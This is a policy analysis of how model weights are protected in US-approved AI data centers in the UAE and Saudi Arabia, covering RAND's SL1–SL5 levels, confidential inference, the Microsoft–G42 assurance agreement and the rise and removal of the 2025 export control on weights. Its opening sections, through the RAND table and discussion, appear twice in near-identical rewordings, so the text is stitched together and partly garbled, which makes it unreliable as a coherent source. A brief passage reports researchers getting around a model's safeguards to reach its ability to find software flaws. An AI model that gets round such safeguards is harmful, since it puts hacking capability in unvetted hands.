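# Model-weight security in the UAE and Saudi AI data-center deals

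## Model weights, the Gulf data centers and the companies involved

Since 2024 the United States has let companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia obtain large numbers of advanced AI chips for data centers in return for promises about security. The best-known site is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). OpenAI and its partners plan a 1-gigawatt cluster of chips there, called Stargate UAE. Governments and companies have published few of the detailed terms for any of these sites.

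### What weights are and why someone would steal them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs still explains why a rival might prefer stealing weights to training its own model.

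According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer cannot see or refuse requests made to the stolen copy, or cut off the thief's access. This matters most for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, because some of its abilities, such as hacking, may be a national security concern. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

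The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which helps defenders a little because large files take longer to steal. One terabyte takes just over two hours to cross a link of one gigabit per second, or about three months if hardware throttles the link to a thousandth of that speed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over such limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and others thinking them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

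### Why a data center that serves a model must hold a copy

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Software splits the request into tokens, and the chips combine those tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to produce one new token, then repeat the process for the next. The chips need the weights in their memory to do this. A large model is spread over many chips, and each group of chips that answers requests on its own needs a full set of weights, so a busy site holds many copies at once.

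Encryption reduces the exposure of model weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, based on an approach called confidential computing, that keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a small trusted program on the server that runs the model. A separate key server releases the key only after the model server has proved cryptographically what software it is running. But the program still has to decrypt the weights for the chips to use them, and Anthropic wrote that for the time being it would rely on its compute providers for security at the physical data center. Control of the building therefore still matters, even when a developer encrypts everything it can.

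A company can avoid placing secret weights in the Gulf by serving customers there from elsewhere, or by running only models whose weights are already public, since RAND saw no value in guarding one particular copy of those. The Stargate UAE partners instead promised "low latency inferencing", which means answering requests from nearby, in their joint announcement on the Emirati president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes capacity for users within 2,000 miles. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, an Abu Dhabi government pilot that uses OpenAI models to check food-import rules is already in production, with the computation on chips "within UAE data centres". If that is accurate, a copy of at least one OpenAI model is in the UAE today.

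### Chips and weights need different protection

A security deal can protect chips against diversion and model weights against copying. Diversion happens when chips, or the use of them, reach a party that the United States has not approved. For example, a smuggler might resell the hardware, or a front company might rent time on it over the internet. Guarding against diversion means counting machines, screening customers and watching what they run. These measures might not catch the theft of weights, because copying a file leaves every chip in place.

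Public discussion of the Gulf deals is mostly about diversion. The joint announcement of Stargate UAE and OpenAI's own post both mention security, but neither uses the word "weights". In October 2026, the business news outlet EnterpriseAM compared the Emirati and Saudi arrangements, and the compliance question it examined was whether smuggling networks could obtain American technology. Two earlier instruments did cover weights: the 2024 assurance agreement between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42, and the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025.

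Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, so keeping chips from a thief also limits what the thief can do with a stolen model. That protection is weakest inside a large data center, which holds both the weights and the chips.

### RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the scale that security specialists use for the security of model weights. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts, listed 38 ways to attack, and defined five security levels based on the attacker each should stop. The last column gives one measure that RAND introduced at each level.

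| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
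| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on the output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND said it offered the lists of measures for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own judgment unless an outsider has checked it. The scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up, so meeting SL2 does not imply any defense against a dishonest technician.

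RAND's scale mostly assumes that a foreign state would steal weights in secret, which fits the Gulf badly. RAND did warn that securing weights would be significantly harder for organizations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil, but it named no country. The warning was also about where a company is based, and the developers here are American, with only the buildings in the Gulf. I would still apply it to the buildings, because a host government can send in police or soldiers, and RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-in and military takeover.

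## Model weights, the Gulf data centers and the companies involved

Since 2024 the United States has let companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia obtain large numbers of advanced AI chips in return for promises about security. The chips go into data centers, and the best-known project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity at full size. That could equal a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). OpenAI and its partners plan a 1-gigawatt cluster of chips there called Stargate UAE. Governments and companies have published few of the detailed terms for any of these sites.

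### What weights are and why someone would steal them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so GPT-4's training bill would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the gap between the two costs still explains why a rival might prefer theft to training.

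According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer has no control over the stolen copy, so it cannot see or refuse requests or close the user's account. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because some of their abilities, such as hacking, may be a national security concern. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

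Frontier model weights are slightly harder to steal because they run to terabytes. One terabyte takes just over two hours to cross a link of one gigabit per second. If hardware throttles the link to a thousandth of that speed, sending that terabyte takes about three months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

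### Why a data center that serves a model must hold a copy

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Software splits each request into tokens, and the chips combine those tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the response one token at a time. To do this, the chips must hold the weights in their memory. A large model's weights span many chips, and each group of chips that answers requests on its own needs a full copy, so a busy site holds many copies at once.

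Encryption reduces the exposure of model weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a form of confidential computing in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted program on the server that runs the model. A separate key server releases the decryption key only after the model's server has proved cryptographically what software it is running. But the program still has to decrypt the weights for the chips to use them, and Anthropic wrote that for the time being it would rely on its compute providers for physical data center security. Even a developer that encrypts everything it can therefore still depends on whoever controls the building.

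A company can avoid placing secret weights in the Gulf by serving customers there from elsewhere, or by running only models whose weights are already public, since RAND saw no value in guarding any particular copy of those. But in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the joint announcement on the Emirati president's website, the partners promised "low latency inferencing", which means answering requests from nearby. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes capacity for users within 2,000 miles. An Abu Dhabi government pilot that checks food-import rules already uses OpenAI models in production, with the computation on chips "within UAE data centres", according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. If that is accurate, a copy of at least one OpenAI model is in the UAE today.

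### Chips and weights need different protection

A security deal can protect chips against diversion and model weights against copying. Diversion happens when chips, or the use of them, reach a party that the United States has not approved. For example, a smuggler might resell the hardware, or a front company might rent time on it over the internet. Guarding against diversion means counting machines, screening customers and watching what they run. These measures would not necessarily catch the theft of weights, because a thief can copy the file without removing any chips.

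Public discussion of the Gulf deals is mostly about diversion. The partners promised security in both the joint announcement of Stargate UAE and OpenAI's own post, but neither contains the word "weights". When the business news outlet EnterpriseAM compared the Emirati and Saudi arrangements in October 2026, it examined compliance in terms of how well each country keeps smuggling networks away from American technology. Weights were covered earlier, in the 2024 assurance agreement between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 and in the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025.

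Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, so keeping chips from a thief also limits what the thief can do with a stolen model. That protection is weakest inside a large data center, which holds both the weights and the chips.

### RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5

RAND's 2024 report also introduced a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the type of attacker it should stop. RAND defined the levels after interviewing more than thirty experts and listing 38 ways to attack weights.

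| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | A measure RAND added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
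| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on the output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND offered the measures for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own judgment unless an outsider has checked it. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, so a site that meets SL2 may have little defense against a dishonest technician.

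RAND's scale mostly assumes that a foreign state would try to steal weights in secret, which fits the Gulf badly. RAND also warned that organizations based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically would find it significantly harder to protect weights, though it named no country. That warning was about where a company is based, and the developers here are American, with only the data centers in the Gulf. It still applies to the data centers, because a host government can send in police or soldiers, and RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-in and military takeover.

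RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024, and later work has built on the levels without redefining them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five levels for protecting research know-how. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements that would let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They described the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their SL5 network has no outside connection and supports training and internal use, so it does not cover sites that answer requests from the public. They also found a gap in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that the partners chose for Stargate UAE. The chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and vendors do not design against physical attack.

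### Who the parties are

A data center's host owns the land, building and power supply, and its operator runs the computers day to day and decides who may use them. The two can be different companies. For example, the Emirati telecom firm du is developing a large facility with Microsoft as main tenant, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Du is the host, and Microsoft would normally operate its own machines.

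G42 is Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI group. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described G42 as leading a consortium with US partners. G42 is also building Stargate UAE. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing and runs sites in the United States and the UAE.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so an Emirati state investor owns part of companies whose weights the Gulf sites may hold. RAND's SL4 list includes vetting investors for this sort of reason. The size of the Gulf stakes is mostly unknown. EnterpriseAM found that no Gulf investor in Anthropic reached the 5% stake that requires disclosure.

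The main Saudi company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, according to the joint announcement, though OpenAI's own post does not mention this arrangement. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and network security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner, but its role is not stated. Microsoft is the other party to G42's 2024 assurance agreement and will be the main tenant of du's facility. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one of eight American firms with license-free status for their UAE projects. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*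 (Skidmore, 2026) reports that xAI briefly became SpaceXAI and describes its data center as SpaceX's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these parties may receive the chips. It can license a sale or write a standing permission into its regulations, as it did for named entities in the UAE in July 2026. AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same approvals as Nvidia's. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion.

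### Where construction stands

The partners said in 2025 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would go live in 2026. No news report up to the end of November 2026 announced that they were running. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company saying work "never stopped" during the war with Iran. On November 17, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press-release item, described the phase as "supposed to be live this year". The phase is most likely close to completion but not yet open.

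The later phases are less certain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 expand their existing partnership with an investment and the assurance agreement |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues an export rule covering chips and some model weights |
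| May 2025 | BIS says it will rescind the January rule |
| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launches Humain |
| May 15, 2025 | The US and UAE presidents unveil the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus |
| May 22, 2025 | G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announce Stargate UAE |
| November 2025 | The United States and Saudi Arabia sign a memorandum on AI |
| November 2025 | Washington approves the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain |
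| March 2026 | Iranian strikes damage Amazon data centers in the UAE |
| July 2026 | BIS publishes its rule on chips for the UAE |
| September 2026 | Reuters reports the plan to split up the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 2, 2026 | Abu Dhabi bodies and OpenAI sign four agreements, one of them for the state oil company ADNOC |
| December 31, 2026 | The partners' target year for the first 200 megawatts ends |

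## Two earlier instruments that dealt with model weights

The 2024 assurance agreement is a private contract between Microsoft and G42, and neither company has published its text. The January 2025 export rule was public law and required a license to send the weights of the most heavily trained closed models abroad. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the rule from the regulations in November 2026. Since then, no US export category has covered model weights.

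### Microsoft's stake and G42's break with Chinese suppliers

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies planned to sell cloud and AI services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

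Washington had reasons to distrust G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that the company had faced both spying allegations over its ties to a suspected spyware app and claims that it could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* adds the case of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm that took part in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, according to Wired. DarkMatter closed after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. If so, the group that hosts the chips may employ people who know how to break into computers.

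G42 responded by giving up Chinese suppliers and investments. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its holdings in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms a month earlier. G42 also said it was scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei, though one representative admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

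CSIS doubted that the break was complete. Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. China, which has retaliated against similar steps by other countries, made no public complaint. As of 2021, the Emirati telecom company e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 company that builds Microsoft's data centers. In February 2024, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centers.

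The hardware matters more to the security of the weights than the shareholdings do, because an attacker could enter the network through a compromised router but not through a stake in ByteDance. There is also better evidence that the hardware was removed, although the witnesses worked for Microsoft, which needed Washington's approval for the deal.

### What is known of the assurance agreement

The contract's full name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading because no government is a party to it. Microsoft described it as an agreement between itself and G42, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Each company has to give security assurances to its home government, according to a May 2024 Reuters interview with Smith, carried in full by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. At that time the two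 governments had no direct agreement on the transfer of sensitive technology.

Most of what is public about the terms comes from Microsoft or from press reports.

| Subject | What is known | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | G42 checks who is using Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Microsoft executives, to Reuters |
| Changes in US law | G42 must comply with US regulations as they change | Microsoft executives, to Reuters |
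| Surveillance | G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance | Semafor's reporting, cited by CSIS |
| Sharing with others | G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries | Semafor's reporting, cited by CSIS |
| Audits | US Defense Department contractors test the Microsoft-operated sites for breaches that China could exploit | Semafor's reporting, cited by CSIS |
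| Penalties | Microsoft can fine G42 and enforce the fine through arbitration in London | Microsoft, to Reuters |
| Model weights | The companies had not settled how to protect them as of May 2024 | Smith, to Reuters |

London arbitration spares Microsoft from relying on Emirati courts, and Microsoft said it could seize G42's assets in many countries. This is a real remedy for a breach of contract, but it has two weaknesses as protection for weights. A fine comes after the theft and does not recover the stolen weights. Microsoft would also have to bring the case against a company that it partly owns and whose board includes its president. No reported term lets the US government bring a case, so the government's leverage lies in the export licenses that Microsoft needs for the chips.

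In 2024, Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on these terms. Smith called the provisions for government approval "informal" and said that companies could tell clearly what Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, approved or rejected. Raimondo left office in January 2025, and an informal understanding with her gives little assurance about what her successors will approve.

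The duty to follow US regulations as they change could have made up for some of this. Those regulations included the January 2025 export rule, which controlled model weights, and London arbitration could have provided another way to enforce it. But BIS never enforced the rule and removed it in November 2026, and since then the duty has added nothing on weights.

### The second phase that would have exported weights

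Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase in which Microsoft would export crucial components of AI technology, including model weights, but he gave no firm timeline. The deal needed approval from the Commerce Department, but no regulation then restricted the export of AI models, so the department's legal authority was over the chips.

Smith also described the main technical obstacle, which was that developers could encrypt weights in storage and in transit but not while the chips were using them. He thought promising ways of doing that were at least a year away. In the meantime, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the parts of a data center that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter them.

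An inner vault would help against a dishonest technician employed by the host, because the technician could work on the power or cooling without going near the servers. It would not help against an attacker who came in over the network, and it would only delay a host government that sent in police. Smith's estimate about encryption was reasonable, since Anthropic published its confidential inference design the following year.

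Neither Microsoft nor G42 appears to have announced the start of the second phase, but weights have probably reached the UAE. CSIS learned from executives of both companies that G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. Together they would hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and run Azure for AI inference. If Microsoft serves a closed model from those chips, that model's weights are in the data center. The food-import pilot that uses OpenAI models is further evidence, although Gulf News did not identify it as part of the Microsoft deal.

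Whether this is the second phase depends on whether Smith meant, by exporting weights, copying a model to machines the company operates itself or handing the file to G42. The company keeps control of the file in the first case, subject to whatever the host can do to the building, but gives it up altogether in the second. There is good circumstantial evidence that the first has happened and no public evidence of the second. Smith's worry about protecting weights applies to both.

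### The chip license of late 2024

According to CSIS, the US government reportedly approved export licenses for H100 chips bound for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in late 2024. BIS does not publish its licenses. The closest public account of the conditions comes from G42 documents that the company shared with the CSIS researchers, which listed these US license requirements among G42's controls:

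- restrictions on dealing with companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- conformity inspections
- a duty to notify BIS of any noncompliance
- record retention
- computer security monitoring

Most of these conditions guard against diversion. Security monitoring could also catch someone copying weights if it covers the traffic leaving the servers. The list does not show whether it does, and none of the conditions mentions weights.

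G42 told the researchers that it had gone further than the license and Microsoft required, voluntarily adopting more than 100 controls from a catalog that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for information systems. When checking customers, it also paid particular attention to anyone training frontier models. CSIS thought many of the measures were standard in commercial data centers and said it could not judge their worth without much more detail about how G42 applied them. G42 and Microsoft claimed only that the site the researchers toured matched typical US commercial standards. CSIS found no evidence against that claim, but questioned whether commercial controls in the UAE or the United States would be enough against state attackers.

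Unlike the assurance agreement, even a modest license lets BIS penalize an exporter that breaks a condition and refuse the next license. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were too high and were driving customers to less strict competitors, which suggests that the conditions changed how the company worked.

### How the January 2025 rule controlled weights

Under US export law, BIS gives each controlled type of goods, software or technology a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the regulations specify which destinations require a license for items with that code. No code covered model weights until January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091.

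The code applied to closed-weight models, those whose weights have not been published by their developers, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the license requirement as worldwide. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. The 50,000 to 60,000 chips planned for Microsoft's largest UAE site would reach 10^26 operations in about three weeks at full speed, and would take longer in practice. BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

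A threshold based on training operations is easy to check, because a developer knows how much computing it used. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The small model's weights might then fall below the threshold. BIS could adjust the threshold, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, but changing the number does not solve this problem.

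Two further provisions dealt with weights that were not shipped from the United States. One was a foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with American technology as subject to American law. It extended the control to some weights produced in other countries. This mattered for the Gulf because the control would otherwise not have applied to a company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi on American chips, since the company would not have exported the weights from the United States.

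The other provision concerned companies that rent out computing. If a foreign customer trained a covered model on a rented American cluster and then downloaded the weights to its own country, the cloud provider might have helped to break the export rules. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether such a customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a license if necessary.

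The rule did not restrict published weights or closed weights below the threshold. For covered items, an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed the need to apply for a license, depending on the parties and countries involved. The rule sorted countries into tiers to decide which exceptions and conditions applied. The UAE was not in the top tier, which was reserved for the closest U.S. allies.

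For chips, the rule expanded a program under which BIS would vet a data-center operator once, after which suppliers could ship to it without a separate license each time. It divided the program, called Data Center Validated End User, into a universal version for companies that are based in the United States or a close ally and build in many countries, and a national version for an operator in one country. Approved operators had to meet security requirements that BIS listed in a supplement to the regulations. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but BIS gave them until January 2026 to meet three paragraphs of that supplement. Emirati officials had told CSIS that the program was a promising step because it offered a predictable route to American technology.

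### Copying a closed model to Abu Dhabi under the January 2025 rule

Suppose an American lab had trained a closed model in Texas with 3 × 10^26 operations and wanted to copy the weights to servers it owned and ran in a rented hall in Abu Dhabi. Under the rule as BIS wrote it, the lab would have worked through the following steps.

1. The lab would classify the file. The weights were unpublished and the training run was three times the threshold, so ECCN 4E091 applied.
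2. It would ask whether copying was an export. It was, because the file would leave the United States. Under US export law it does not matter that the lab would own the servers at the other end and sell nothing.
3. It would check the destination. The license requirement was worldwide, so it covered the UAE.
4. It would look for an exception. The lab's strongest argument was that it was American and was sending the file to itself, with no foreign company receiving it. Artificial Intelligence Authorization was the exception to examine, and the lab would have had to satisfy its conditions on the parties, the location and security.
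5. If no exception fitted, the lab would apply for a license and try to overcome the presumption of denial, most plausibly by showing how it would protect the weights at the site.

The rule also covered transfers within a country, so if a lab had moved its weights to Abu Dhabi, giving them to G42 there would have needed a separate authorization. This is the most useful part of the rule for a site with a foreign host, because it distinguished a US company using its own model in the Gulf from one giving or selling the model to the host.

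ECCN 4E091 would not have applied to customers who sent requests to the model and received answers, because they would not have been receiving weights. The chips in the servers needed their own license or exception.

### From an unenforced control to none

BIS never made any lab follow these steps. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission and told its officials not to enforce it. The department later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only started the rescission process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also found that the department had published two versions of the announcement, one using the word "announced" for the rescission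 and the other using "initiated".

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the department could stop enforcing the rule without notifying Congress. GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that the blanket order not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that it was only choosing how to use its enforcement staff. GAO replied that an order covering every company and every requirement went well beyond setting priorities, and noted that the order had suspended the license requirement for weights.

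GAO's decision did not restart enforcement, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. A lab that copied a covered model to Abu Dhabi during this period may have broken the rule, though the chance of a penalty was small because the lab could cite the government's announcement that it would not enforce it.

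BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 to clear up part of the confusion, but it covered chips, not model weights. It confirmed that companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes still needed a license for advanced chips, even for subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS reasoned that this requirement dated from 2023 and so did not depend on the January 2025 rule. That reasoning cannot support a license requirement for weights, because the January 2025 rule was the first to control them.

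BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, completed the rescission and stated that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what the interim rule removed, including the control on model weights (ECCN 4E091), the provision on foreign-produced weights, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception and the approval program for data centers.

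| Period | Status of the weight control | What copying a covered model to Abu Dhabi required |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 13, 2025 | None existed | No license for the weights |
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | In the regulations, with compliance not yet due | No license yet |
| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | In the regulations, with officials under orders not to enforce it | A license or exception on paper, but not in practice |
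| From November 19, 2026 | Removed | No license for the weights, unless BIS has imposed one on the developer by letter |

### What the same copying needs in December 2026

The lab in the example can now copy its model to its own servers in Abu Dhabi without BIS's permission for the weights. It still needs a license for the chips, because the November rule requires one for advanced chips going to the UAE unless only preapproved entities take part. A chip license can include conditions on how the site operates, so BIS could in principle add terms about weights, though it would not publish them.

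BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, gaining access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

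A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not address Fable. While the requirements were in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to place either model on a server in Abu Dhabi, unless an exemption covered the site. It is unclear whether the requirements still stand.

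The letters did not rely on ECCN 4E091, so removing that code does not cancel them. The department instead cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown thought both uses were novel. The government had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told industry in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the first letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

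A developer's freedom to place weights in the Gulf can therefore end without notice. A letter can also reach further than ECCN 4E091 did, because it can cover customers who only send requests to a model. But the department has to know that a particular model is dangerous before it sends a letter, and by then a copy may already be in Abu Dhabi. ECCN 4E091 would have required the developer to apply for a license, or qualify for an exception, before exporting the weights.

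### Whether dropping the weight control was right

BIS called the January 2025 rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also argued that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to the research firm Kharon. Emirati officials had made a similar complaint to CSIS before the rule appeared. One objected to a US country list that grouped the UAE with what he called "our crazy neighbors". Microsoft and Emirati officials also said Huawei was using slow American chip approvals to win back customers.

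These arguments are strong against limits on chips, which a Gulf buyer notices immediately, but weaker against the control on weights. A customer in Dubai does not much care whether the weights behind an American service are stored in Abu Dhabi or Virginia, as long as the answers arrive quickly and the service meets any rules on where the customer's data may go.

A better argument for dropping the weight control in particular is that the developer already has a reason to guard its model, since it loses the most money if a rival steals it, and knows more about its own security than a licensing officer does. Secrecy may also preserve a lead for less time than the drafters assumed. A senior executive at an American AI company told CSIS in late 2024 that the supposed 18-month lead over Chinese firms was "clearly wrong", after Alibaba released the weights of a strong model for anyone to download.

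The first half of that argument fails where the developer's interest and the country's interest differ. A developer whose weights are stolen loses revenue, but it does not suffer all the harm if a hostile state uses the model for hacking. It also has a commercial reason to accept some risk in the Gulf, where governments are offering power, land and money. The June 2026 letters show that the administration that dropped the control came to regard some closed models as too dangerous to send abroad freely. The letters also weaken the second half of the argument, because the government would have had little reason to stop exports of Mythos if rivals could already download an equally capable model.

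The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the January rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. The prediction also proved correct for chips. The think tank FDD (2026) argued in June that Chinese firms tied to the military had gained far more computing power than they could have bought at home, and that Commerce needed clearer and stronger rules. The November rule addresses part of that criticism by restricting data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but it does not replace the control on weights.

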